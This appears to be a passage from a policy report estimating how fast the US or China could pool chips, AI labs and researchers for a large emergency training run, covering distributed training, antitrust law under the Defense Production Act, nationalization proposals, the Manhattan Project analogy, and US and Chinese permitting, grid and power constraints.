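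Bigger clusters also break down more often. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, and the training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a pool of 500,000 chips would have one every six minutes. Engineers would have to keep the rest of the cluster running while they replaced the failed part.

If these problems cut the chips' achieved speed from 40 percent of their peak to 30 percent, the pooled run would take 39 days instead of 29. At 20 percent it would take 58 days, still 87 days less than one company would need alone.

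### Joining distant sites

Rival companies' chips are in different places, and the links between sites are much slower than those inside a building. To train a model with 400 billion weights, the sites would have to send about 800 gigabytes at each exchange, at two bytes for the correction to each weight. That takes 64 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If each training step takes 20 seconds to calculate, the chips would sit idle for about three-quarters of the time.

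Engineers can lay more fiber or have the sites exchange updates less often. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine them. With one exchange every 100 steps, the 64-second wait would add only about 3 percent to training time. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same data.

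*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest public training run over ordinary internet connections, which produced a model with 72 billion weights using machines that anyone could contribute. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, had trained a model with 10 billion weights, and another, Psyche Consilience, was working on one with 40 billion. Covenant-72B scored close to models of similar size trained in single data centers, but the comparison is loose because the models were trained on different data.

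These projects are still tiny compared with frontier training runs. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or piece of text. INTELLECT-1 used a trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Even if Covenant-72B had used ten times as many tokens as INTELLECT-1, it would have needed about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1 percent of the example run.

The big companies' own training runs are more relevant, but the companies publish few details about them. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it had done the same with GPT-4.5. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected new sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with dedicated fiber so they could work on one training job. Each company planned its sites and network together, which rivals forced to cooperate in an emergency could not do.

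### Mixing different makers' chips

Engineers write software for Nvidia's chips with tools that do not work on Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's, so a mixed pool would need several versions of the same training program. The chips also run at different speeds. If 50,000 fast chips and 50,000 half as fast receive equal shares of the work, the fast ones are idle half the time, and the pool runs no faster than the fast chips would alone. Giving the slower chips less work would raise the total to the equivalent of 75,000 fast chips, at best.

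Little public research tests such mixtures at scale. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) proposes a method for training across distant clusters with unequal hardware, which cuts communication by up to a third compared with earlier methods. The models it tested had only 2 to 9 billion weights, and the smallest was trained on 16 Nvidia chips of the same type.

Dividing the chips by task would be simpler. Nvidia chips could do the training while Google's and Amazon's served customers or generated practice problems and answers for the new model. Anthropic rents all three kinds, so at least one company has staff who know how to use them.

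### What a pool could do with several models

Copying a model is easy, because a trillion weights at two bytes each would fit on a single large drive. Combining two models is much harder. Companies choose different numbers of layers and connect them differently, so the weights of one model have no counterpart in the other. Even two models with the same design usually store what they have learned in different places if they were trained separately, so averaging their weights would produce a model that performs far worse than either.

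A pool would therefore have to choose one model and continue training it. The other models could still write code or answer questions for it to learn from. The choice would be political as well as technical, because engineers from the other companies would have to learn a system that the winner's engineers already knew. The government would probably lose less time by naming a lead company on the first day than by spending two months on a fair comparison.

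### Can a government take over a team?

The researchers are the hardest part to pool because much of their knowledge is tacit. They learned it by practice and never wrote it down, such as which warning signs in a training run are harmless or why an earlier experiment failed.

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, builds an argument against coercion on this point. The blogger spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory and wrote the essay after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. It sets the legal questions aside and assumes that a determined government will get its way. In the invented scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove safety behavior from a model. Staff stop working late, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and managers have to reorganize the teams.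 Investors take fright, the company can't pay for the computing power it has ordered, and the government rescues it in return for board seats. By then the best models come from somewhere else.

According to the essay, staff can resist because the best researchers are scarce, many are already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. It also cites Meta, which offered researchers tens of millions of dollars and had still not caught up. A government could use other measures, such as faster visas for people who join an approved laboratory, but none of them can make a researcher do good work.

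Events since February support only part of this. According to the essay, a public fight with the government would frighten investors even before any seizure. But Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the dispute took place, and banks were still financing its equipment in October. The government never forced Anthropic to retrain a model, so the prediction about staff remains untested.

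The argument also applies better to a long race than to a first breakout run. The scenario unfolds over many months, whereas a pooled run might last two months. If every American laboratory had joined the pool, someone who left could not simply move to a rival frontier laboratory.

A few departures could still do damage if they came from the small group able to manage such a run. Researchers who had supported the treaty might quit on principle. The essay notes that automation could weaken their position. If AI systems do more of the research, a laboratory may come to depend on 15 executives instead of 200 researchers, and governments have long experience of pressuring executives.

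### Voluntary agreements under section 708

American competitors that shared chips and research plans would risk breaking antitrust law. White & Case (2020), a law firm, warns that some kinds of cooperation can lead to criminal prosecution and to class actions for triple damages. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the President can approve a voluntary agreement between companies and give them a defense against antitrust suits and prosecutions. Unlike the act's priority and financing powers, section 708 has no expiry date.

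The text of the law, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, lays down these steps:

1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs.
2. The official in charge consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before approaching companies, and gets the Attorney General's approval.
3. The government announces each drafting meeting at least seven days ahead, chairs it and keeps a full transcript.
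4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General finds that nothing less harmful to competition would do.

An agreement lasts five years and can be renewed. The department in charge needs its own procedural rules and must publish them at least 30 days before they take effect. The Energy Department already has such rules, according to PolicyRisk's *Energy Department Streamlines Voluntary Deals Under Defense Production Act* (2025), so a pool built around its laboratories could skip that step.

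In theory the process could take a few weeks, but it took longer in the pandemic. Trump authorized agreements on medical supplies on March 27, 2020, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency published a draft 53 days later, which still needed the Attorney General's approval. A similar delay would use up almost half of the 116 days that pooling could save.

The protection also has gaps. Until 1975 the President could grant companies outright immunity, but Congress replaced this with a defense that they must prove in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). A company must show that it followed the rules and stayed within the agreement, and that officials actively supervised the work. The defense probably does not cover state consumer-protection suits. Meetings can be closed for reasons such as national security,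 but the Attorney General's finding must be published, so section 708 would be hard to use for a government secretly violating a treaty.

The agreement is also voluntary. It lets companies cooperate, but the government would still need contracts or priority ratings to move their chips.

### Buying the chips or the companies

The government could also buy the chips itself. Dodge (2024) argues in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* that AI chips probably qualify as an industrial resource or critical technology, which the government can buy under Title III of the act. Dodge had a public computing service in mind, and a training cluster would need its own appropriation.

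Requisition would be harder, because the act no longer includes a power to take property. A new law could even nationalize whole companies, but the government would have to compensate their owners. Compensation for a company worth $500 billion would be more than 150 times the price of the 100,000 chips in the example. If jhallard is right about the staff, some would leave and the company would lose part of that value. Renting the chips for five months would be far cheaper and would raise fewer objections.

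### The nationalization debate of 2026

Most people in the American debate over nationalization are concerned with who should profit from AI and who should control its dangers, and few have argued about speed.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax, paid in shares, that would give the public half ownership of the big AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Trump said in June that his economic ideas and Sanders's "aren't that far apart", according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, which opposes both. Trump officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about federal stakes or profit sharing. *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, predicted full nationalization within two years as a warning to other executives.

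Others want to go further than shares. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the models to serve democratic values instead of profits. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman has mused that it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes milder forms of control, including "golden shares" that would let governments veto decisions threatening public safety.

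Opponents say officials would choose badly. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer rejects both outright ownership and "soft" nationalization through equity stakes or profit sharing. He argues that companies discover what works by competing, and that a government that owned some of them would have to decide which deserved support. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax". Roytburg (2026) reports in *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan* that Michael Bloomberg said Trump's plan would make George Orwell blush.

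Government shareholdings alone would do little to help a breakout. They might bring in money, and the government's Intel stake had risen almost sixfold when betterthanrandom described it in *Wind of change*. But a passive owner cannot send a company's chips to a rival. Thierer's point about competition is stronger for a long race than for a single training run with a known method. Schneier and Sanders's condition could also be met under a treaty, because a cap on training might drive investors away and make the companies much cheaper to buy.

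### The Manhattan Project as a model

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of a pooled national effort. The Army took charge in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, about 35 months later. The project cost around $2 billion at the time and employed more than 120,000 people at its peak.

The Manhattan Project pooled companies by contract, without merging them. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. The government owned the plants and everything they made. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* emphasizes the Army's supporting role in building and guarding the sites where scientists could work.

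Even the Manhattan Project had to compete for supplies. It started with a modest priority rating, AA-3. In September 1942 its director, General Leslie Groves, persuaded Donald Nelson of the War Production Board to let him use the top rating, AAA, for urgent needs. The project's routine orders did not get an AA-1 rating until July 1944.

Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared Germany would build the bomb first. When that fear faded, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, and in July 1945 seventy scientists signed a petition asking for limits on the bomb's use. Most of the project's scientists stayed until the work was done. A sense of emergency can evidently hold a team together for years, but it would hold AI researchers together only if they believed the emergency was real.

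The comparison has other weaknesses. None of the contractors was selling atomic bombs, so pooling them took no product away from paying customers. Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, points out that the military keeps nuclear weapons under close guard, whereas AI companies make money by spreading their models as widely as possible. A company in a national pool would have to guard its models closely and also distribute them widely. CAFE, a legal commentary site, objects to applying the analogy to the Genesis Mission. The government owned the bomb and Congress had declared war, while the mission has private partners whose commercial terms were still undecided.

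The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants to enrich uranium and produce plutonium. A new AI project could skip the equivalent stage if a treaty had left the data centers running. If the chips were gone, the Manhattan Project's three years would be a more realistic comparison.

### Merging laboratories in China

China has a comparable precedent in its nuclear weapons program. In the late 1950s and 1960s the government gathered scientists from universities and research institutes to build the weapons, and from 1962 a committee under Premier Zhou Enlai settled disputes between ministries. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the Manhattan Project's real lessons were about talent and steady research funding, and that Beijing now applies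 them.

The Chinese government has also merged large companies quickly. It announced the merger of the country's two main train makers, CSR and CNR, at the end of 2014, and the combined company, CRRC, began trading the following June. But the state controlled both, and they had been a single company until 2000. DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, by contrast, have private founders and shareholders.

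Beijing has so far preferred to divide the work among private AI companies. In 2017 the science ministry named a "national team" and assigned each member a field, such as self-driving cars for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. The companies stayed independent and kept competing, and all of the larger ones later built their own chatbots. A temporary pool under one lead laboratory seems more likely than a merger, since Beijing could arrange it without deciding who owned what.

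Chinese laboratories would gain more than American ones from sharing chips, because each has fewer. They would also find it harder to combine different types of chips, because they have several generations of Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a new model on Huawei chips with Huawei's engineers on site, then went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model.

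China has more control over whether researchers leave. Its labor law allows agreements that keep senior staff from joining a competitor for up to two years, if the employer pays them. In early 2025 officials reportedly told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, and DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. Such measures would make it harder for team members to move abroad during a training run. But they can't make a ByteDance engineer explain to a competitor's staff why an earlier run failed. Researchers who expect to lose their passports may also move abroad while the treaty is still in force.

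## Permits, environmental review and grid connection in the United States

Pooled chips still need a building with enough electricity. A company that builds a new data center in the United States usually needs approval from a county, a state environmental agency and a utility, and sometimes from the federal government. A president could shorten some of these steps by signing an order, but the company can't complete others until a factory delivers a turbine or a transformer.

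The example cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts (MW), counting servers and cooling at the rates Berg and Ho use. The largest AI companies' new sites reach a gigawatt (1,000 MW), enough to power around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

### From land purchase to full power

Suppose a company buys farmland for a one-gigawatt data center. It first asks the county to rezone the land for industry. County staff review the plans, residents speak at public hearings, and elected officials vote.

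The company also applies to the state for an air permit, because gas turbines and diesel backup generators emit nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. A large gas plant counts as a major source under the federal Clean Air Act, so before construction starts, officials must decide which pollution controls are the best available. The act gives them a year once the application is complete. The company also needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers if the builders will fill in wetlands, and it may need state approval to draw or discharge cooling water.

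Meanwhile, the utility carries out a load study. Its engineers model how a gigawatt of demand from the new customer would affect voltages and power lines, then list the equipment the utility would have to add. This usually includes a substation with several large transformers, and perhaps a new high-voltage line.

The durations below are rough, because counties, states and utilities differ widely:

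| Step | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Local zoning | 3 to 12 months |
| Air permit | a few months for backup generators, 12 to 18 months for a large gas plant |
| Water and wetlands permits | 2 to 12 months, longer for difficult sites |
| Federal environmental review, where it applies | 1 to 4 years |
| Utility's load study | 6 to 18 months |
| Grid upgrades | 2 to 5 years, longer for major new lines |
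| Large transformers | 2 to 4 years from the order |
| Large gas turbines | 3 to 5 years from the order, sometimes more |

Many of these steps can overlap. If zoning takes 9 months and construction another 24, the buildings are ready in month 33. But if the load study takes 12 months and the upgrades 36, grid power arrives in month 48, and the finished buildings sit unused for 15 months. Faster zoning would only lengthen that wait. The company could do better by generating electricity on site until the grid connection was ready.

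### Federal environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a "major Federal action" before they take it. A private data center on private land, with county zoning approval and a state air permit, often involves no federal decision, in which case NEPA does not apply. A wetlands permit, a lease of federal land or a federal loan can bring the project under the act.

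Agencies review projects at three levels. A categorical exclusion covers types of action that normally have little effect and need no detailed study. An environmental assessment is a shorter study, and an environmental impact statement is a full one. Since 2023 the law has limited assessments to one year and statements to two, though agencies can extend these limits. Statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took a median of about three and a half years.

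Government help could therefore slow a project down by giving a federal agency a decision to make. Trump addressed this problem in a July 2025 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, agencies presume that NEPA does not apply to financial aid covering less than half of a project's cost. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site typically costs about $30 billion, so the government could contribute almost $15 billion without losing that presumption. Opponents could still challenge the presumption in court, but the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer to agencies on most NEPA questions.

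The order covers AI data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power, and the equipment and power plants that serve them. It directed agencies to find or create categorical exclusions for these projects and called on the Army to consider a standard wetlands permit for them. It also directed the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to look for suitable federal land, including on military bases.

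Counties generally cannot apply their zoning rules to the federal government's own projects on federal land, though a private company leasing the land may still have to follow some state rules. But the lease is itself a federal action, so NEPA applies unless an exclusion covers it. The order also requires the Defense Department to lease its land competitively, which takes time that a president might want to save.

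Congress is considering broader changes. On September 30, 2026, Senate negotiators from both parties presented the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It would penalize agencies that miss the one-year and two-year limits and give opponents 150 days to sue over a federal review or permit, according to The Legal 500. The current limit for many such suits is six years. The bill would also make it harder for a later administration to cancel an approved project and give the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission, more authority over where companies build power lines. Congress had not passed it by late October.

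### The queue for power plants

Utilities and grid operators keep separate connection queues for power plants and for large electricity users, and news reports often confuse the two. A data center waits in the queue for users, but it also depends on the queue for plants if its region needs new ones to supply it.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes the standard figures on power plants waiting to connect to the grid. According to the American Public Power Association's report on the laboratory's July 2026 update, plants and batteries with a combined capacity of 2,061 GW were waiting at the end of 2025. That was 10 percent less than a year earlier and well below the 2023 peak of almost 2,600 GW. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025.

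Most proposed power plants never get built. Of the capacity that entered the grid connection queue between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent. Developers withdraw more than 40 percent of capacity even after signing a connection agreement. In 2025, getting an agreement took a median of well over three years, and reaching operation took more than five.

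The waits have begun to shorten. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, the data company that works with the laboratory on these figures, puts the median wait for plants that started operating in the first half of 2026 at 4.8 years, down from 5.5. The queue had shrunk to 1,919 GW by the end of June. But gas plants, which can run around the clock for a data center and will all need turbines, made up 305 GW of it, 23 percent more than six months earlier.

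### The queue for large users

Figures on the queue for large users are less reliable because developers often ask several utilities to serve the same project before choosing a site. If three developers each want a one-gigawatt data center and each apply to four utilities, they create 12 GW of requests for 3 GW of real demand. A utility may then plan a substation for a customer who withdraws to build elsewhere, and its engineers may have to repeat the studies for the customers behind it in the queue.

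On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for connecting large users or propose new ones within 60 days. It asked them to consider faster studies, fairer ways of dividing transmission costs, and clearer rules for data centers with their own power plants. It also gave them 30 days to explain how they would secure enough generation.

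These orders opened a process but did not themselves change any grid operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026). They also do not cover the operator that serves most of Texas.

Under one of FERC's proposals, a customer that agrees to use less power when supply is short could get a different kind of transmission service and perhaps connect before the utility had finished every upgrade. This would suit a training run particularly well, because engineers can save a model and pause its training. Switching off for 50 hours during heat waves would lengthen the 145-day run by about two days, so connecting even a month sooner would more than make up for the delay.

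### How fast companies have built

Epoch AI estimates construction times from satellite images, permits and company statements. In November 2025 it put the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power at between 1 and 3.6 years for the large American sites it tracked. Several of these times were projections, and all of them exclude the months companies spent getting land and permits before construction.

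The fastest builder has been xAI, now part of SpaceX. It built the first Colossus cluster in Memphis in four months in 2024, using an empty appliance factory and gas turbines on trailers. According to Epoch AI, the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents that September, the size of the example cluster, and twice as many by February 2025.

The much larger Colossus 2 also started with an existing building. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI bought the warehouse in March 2025 and had 200 MW running six months later. The satellite images suggest a slightly slower start, because in early September the cooling equipment was in place but workers had not fully connected the turbines. The table combines the build log in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) with a later Epoch AI estimate. It counts power for computing equipment but not for cooling.

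| Date | Computing power supply | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | land clearing begins | none |
| October 19, 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |

Epoch AI had expected Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt of total power within 12 months. If cooling and other equipment add 40 percent, as Epoch AI usually assumes for such sites, the data center reached a gigawatt between early April and mid-June 2026, after 13 to 15½ months. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the true power is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80 percent of the time.

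For a breakout, the first row with chips matters more than the gigawatt mark. Colossus 2 had nearly three times the chips in the example less than eight months after land clearing began. A company that already had chips and a suitable building could therefore prepare a site in well under a year, provided it could get turbines and permission to run them.

xAI got turbines quickly by leasing them. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI supply chain, describes a fleet of 1,140 MW shared between the two Memphis sites, most of it owned by a joint venture between xAI and the equipment company Solaris. Solaris also appeared to be leasing generators from other companies so that it could deliver sooner.

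### The lawsuit over xAI's turbines

xAI started running many of these turbines without air permits. At the first Colossus it had as many as 35 that the civil rights organization NAACP said were unpermitted. It later removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests it may have done so to get faster approval across the state line. Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted that the turbines were "mobile" and "temporary" because they stayed on trailers, and required no air permit for up to 12 months. By October 2026 there were 69 of them. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the regulator let xAI keep some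 of them for another five months because the permanent, permitted turbines were late.

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens enforce the law when the government does not. It argues that xAI built a power plant without the required permit and so avoided having to install the best available pollution controls. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had stated in January that turbines like those at the plant need permits.

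In June the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the data center supports military operations and that the federal government can end citizen suits. Judge Debra Brown let the department take part but rejected its request on October 19. She wrote that the court "does not consider the United States' national security concerns relevant", as Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's motion and ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

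The rulings let the lawsuit continue but did not shut down the turbines. The NAACP had asked on May 6 for an order to shut them down, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). Brown had still not decided on that request by the end of October, 177 days later, which is long enough for the 145-day training run.

The fines might not deter a company either. The NAACP wants up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). A year of fines at that rate would total about $45 million, while Epoch AI estimated in June that the whole data center's cost was $35.8 billion. The fines would be much higher if a court counted each turbine as a separate violation, but a company racing to build might still accept them. A shutdown order would be far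 more damaging. In August xAI said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, a change that could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

### New York and Texas

Opposition to data centers grew in both parties during 2026. In July, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the first by any state. She argued in her order that New Yorkers should not pay for power lines built for customers who might never arrive. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause on new data center projects that summer because he feared for the grid's reliability.

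*Trump defends AI data center buildout amid pushback* (Deutscher, 2026) also reports new environmental requirements in Pennsylvania. Trump said communities that refused data centers were making a mistake because they would lose jobs and tax revenue. But the projects create few permanent jobs for their size. OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio should employ 35,000 construction workers over six years and about 2,500 people afterwards.

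The Texas pause matters more for a breakout because Epoch AI tracks 15 large AI data centers in Texas, more than in any other state, while New York is not among the top five. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explained that companies chose states like Texas for their natural gas and lighter regulation. The pause shows that a state can withdraw that advantage within weeks, although it does not take power away from sites already running.

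### Who pays in the PJM region

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions up to three years ahead to make sure the region will have enough power plants. When PJM expects more data centers, it buys more capacity, prices rise, and households pay part of the cost before anyone knows whether the data centers will open.

The region's independent market monitor tried to measure this effect in the auction for 2027/28, which brought in about $16.4 billion. As Sofi (2026) explains in *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout*, the monitor removed all existing and expected data centers from the forecast and found that revenue would have been $6.5 billion, or 39.6 percent, lower. Data centers that were not yet operating accounted for about $6.2 billion of the difference.

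The calculation holds most of the power supply fixed, although generators might have expanded or closed plants if they had expected different demand. A price floor and ceiling also distort the result. The auction hit the ceiling of $333.44 per megawatt per day, and the monitor estimates that revenue would have been about $26.3 billion without the limits. The floor kept the modeled price without data centers from falling further, which made their effect look smaller. The $6.5 billion figure is therefore an estimate for one auction under particular rules, and it does not show that data centers alone caused the high price.

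Data-center owners could easily afford their share. At the ceiling price, capacity for a one-gigawatt site costs about $122 million a year, or 0.4 percent of what the site costs to build. In March 2026 the big technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power and grid equipment they need. The dispute is mainly about who pays if a forecast data center never opens, and Sofi points out that no single institution can settle it. Federal regulators oversee the wholesale market, and states set most household rates.

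A mobilization would worsen the region's shortage. PJM's territory has 55 percent of U.S. titanium capacity and half of U.S. aluminum capacity, according to a CSIS analysis that Sofi cites. It also has 48.5 GW of planned data centers, equal to about 30 percent of its peak demand in summer 2025. If the federal government tried to expand munitions production and AI training at the same time, factories and data centers would compete for the same electricity.

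### What a president could suspend

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the federal government its most direct emergency power over electricity. During a war, a sudden rise in demand or another emergency, the Energy Secretary can order temporary grid connections and require power plants to generate. In May 2025, Secretary Chris Wright used this power to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open days before its planned closure, and he has renewed the order repeatedly. An order that conflicts with environmental rules can last up to 90 days and can be renewed. A company that obeys such an order is protected from penalties under those rules.

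One renewal would cover the 145-day run. The secretary could direct power from existing plants to a data center, but only if the lines and transformers could carry it. He might also try to protect turbines like xAI's, but it is unclear whether the section covers a plant that serves a single private customer.

The government would have a stronger case if it owned the turbines. The Clean Air Act lets the President exempt federal pollution sources from many of its requirements for a year at a time if he finds it in the country's paramount interest. A government-owned plant on a military base could therefore start sooner than the same plant on private land.

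| Brake | Who controls it | Could a president suspend it in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Local zoning | city or county | no, but a federal project on federal land can avoid it |
| Air permits | mostly state agencies, under federal law | partly, for federal sources, or for up to four months if a governor asks |
| NEPA review | the federal agency involved | largely, through exclusions and emergency procedures |
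| Load study and connection | utility, grid operator and regulators | partly, through temporary orders under section 202(c) |
| New York and Texas pauses | the governors | no clear power, but he could choose another state or federal land |
| PJM cost dispute | FERC, PJM and the states | no, though Congress could pay the disputed costs |
| Citizen lawsuits | federal courts | no, though Congress could change the law |
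| Transformers and turbines | manufacturers | he can move an order up the queue but cannot shorten production |

Officials have also loosened rules without an emergency. In July 2026 the EPA exempted power plants for data centers from its Acid Rain Program so that companies could build them faster.

A waiver saves no time if the equipment hasn't arrived. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report of waits exceeding five years for some large gas turbines. The government could use priority ratings to reassign turbines from GE Vernova's factory in South Carolina, but not from Siemens Energy's in Germany or Mitsubishi's in Japan. Most large transformers also come from abroad. New American production funded under Trump's April energy determinations would take years to have much effect. Some buyers have stopped waiting for the manufacturers, and SpaceX has begun making turbine blades itself.

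Small turbines make a single breakout site much easier to power. The first 27 turbines in Southaven had a combined capacity of 495 MW, or about 18 MW each, so eight could run the example cluster, with one or two more as spares. Officials could probably take ten trailer-mounted turbines from oil fields or commercial data centers. A program of ten one-gigawatt sites would need about 550, and the government would soon run out of customers to take them from.

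## Power supply and data-center construction in China

China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024, according to Mint's *China's AI power play*, and many of its largest new data centers stand near wind farms and coal plants. Chinese developers therefore have less need than American ones for trailer-mounted turbines, and a shortage of chips would be more likely than a shortage of electricity to delay a Chinese breakout.

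### From a provincial plan to a connected site

A company that wants to build a one-gigawatt data center in Ulanqab, an Inner Mongolian city about 350 kilometers from Beijing, must fit it into the region's computing and energy plans. Central authorities must also approve large projects before construction starts, to limit speculation and duplication, according to Inc. Russia's summary of research by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm.

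The company then needs energy-use approval. Officials check how much electricity the site would consume and how efficiently it would use it. In the national computing hubs, new data centers must cover more than 80 percent of their annual consumption with renewable energy, either directly or by buying certificates. Energy quotas are stricter around Shanghai, where BloombergNEF expects them to limit growth, according to Prensa Libre's *China construye grandes centros de datos lejos de Pekín*.

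Local governments supply the land. The state owns urban land and villages collectively own most farmland, so a city can expropriate fields, compensate the villagers and lease the site to a developer. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* found no organized opposition in Ulanqab but notes that the government rarely tolerates protests.

China's electricity law obliges a grid company to serve customers in its territory, and the company's party-appointed managers have little reason to refuse a priority project. But the company still has to build the lines and substations, and BloombergNEF found that in some regions connecting a data center can take longer than building it. The government's power plan for 2026 to 2030, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, directs officials to plan power and computing projects together.

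Some developers rely less on the public grid by generating their own power. In *China setzt auf grüne KI-Infrastruktur*, Gerke describes a data-center campus in Ulanqab, designed for up to 3 GW, that the wind-turbine maker Envision plans to run largely on its own wind and solar farms and batteries.

### How long construction takes

The table compares the stages with the American durations from the previous section. The construction times for Ulanqab and the United States come from Olcott and Wu's Financial Times report in Al Bayan. The figure for 100 MW sites comes from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a SemiAnalysis study (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

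| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Land and local approval | 3 to 12 months for zoning | no reliable average |
| Environmental or energy-use approval | 1 to 4 years where federal review applies | no reliable average |
| Grid connection | 2 to 5 years for upgrades | longer than construction in some regions |
| Construction | 18 to 24 months | 12 to 18 months in Ulanqab, under 12 for many 100 MW sites |
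| Large transformers | 2 to 4 years | mostly domestic, but few published delivery times |

The total time needed to bring a data center into operation in China is uncertain because data on approvals and connections are missing. One project in Ulanqab gives a rough idea. An executive of VNET, which builds and rents out data centers, scouted the site in 2022, and the first phase has been running since October 2024, according to Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026). That phase therefore took between 22 and 33 months from scouting to operation. Most of the city's Bayin data park took shape in two years, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*.

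These build times are good, but xAI matched them by getting a large cluster running at Colossus 2 in under eight months. China's advantage is that many developers can build quickly at once. In Ulanqab's high-tech zone alone, nearly 30,000 construction workers were building 22 computing projects in 2026.

### How much electricity China has added

China added 550 GW of generating capacity in 2025, about 80 percent of it wind and solar, according to industry figures reported in *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (Ding, Sun and Yang, 2026). The American column below uses rounded figures, mostly from the federal government.

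| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2025 | 550 GW | about 53 GW |
| Capacity added in 2026 | about 270 GW by the end of October | about 86 GW planned for the year |
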